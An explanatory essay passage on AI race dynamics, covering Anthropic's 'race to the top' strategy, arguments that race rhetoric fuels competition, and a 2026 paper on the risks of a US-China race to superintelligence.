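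This is first-hand evidence, but it comes from a chief executive describing the success of his own strategy. He does not name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one fits his account. However, governments at the Seoul summit also pressed companies to write them, so recruits and customers were not the only cause.

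An example with invented figures shows how large a safety cost the hiring mechanism could justify. Suppose a company loses four researchers a year because it lacks some safety practice, and each was worth $2 million more to the company than their replacement. The company gains by adopting the practice if it costs less than $8 million a year. A three-month delay that costs $500 million in sales would have to attract 250 such researchers to pay for itself.

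Companies may copy a leader's good practice because it attracts staff, but they may also feel free to drop a costly one after the leader does. Williams and Freund feared this when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

Amodei concedes a tension in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, though he thinks a company that is behind still has some. But to stay ahead, it has to keep improving its models, which speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and he believes its record justifies the strategy. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgment, because they would have to compare the present with a world in which Anthropic had stayed small or never existed. Improvements in safety practice are easy to point to, but nobody can say how many months sooner dangerous capabilities arrived because Anthropic was competing.

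### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Even the phrase "race to the top" presents AI development as a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such language is dangerous in itself, because it can encourage governments and companies to cut corners on safety and can make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation, for instance as a shared effort with shared benefits.

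In models of AI races, talk could do this in two ways. It can persuade each side that losing would be terrible, which raises what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity and, in their model, the risk of disaster. It can also change what each side expects of the other. When racing and restraint are both stable, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that believes its rival is racing will race too.

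The launch of ChatGPT is a partial example. OpenAI reportedly rushed its release after rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, but Anthropic was holding Claude back from release. A mistaken belief about a rival's plans may have helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to prevent.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the criticism to the United States and China. It describes an American narrative that the race has already begun. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper argues that a race would bring three dangers.

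The United States could lose. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees which one it will be.

A race could also lead to war. Two governments might misjudge each other's AI and enter a conflict that both expect to win. Governments might hand more military decisions to machines, perhaps even those about nuclear weapons. A government that feared falling behind for good might strike early. Other scholars are less worried. James Fearon, for example, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against very advanced AI.

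Finally, both countries could lose control of the AI systems they build. A country gains nothing by building such a system first if it then loses control of it. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore a good reason to hurry only if the winner can use its AI safely, and hurrying makes that less likely.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They recommend that the United States improve safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. Their judgment is provisional, because Chinese intentions could change and are hard to observe. Chinese companies also compete hard for customers, whatever their government wants.

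Calmer language cannot remove a commercial reason to hurry. Google would have lost users to ChatGPT in 2023 even if nobody had called it a race, and a company that pretends to have no competitors will not reassure its investors. Critics of race talk have a stronger case when a rival's intentions are uncertain, because an executive or president who announces a race gives that rival a reason to join it.
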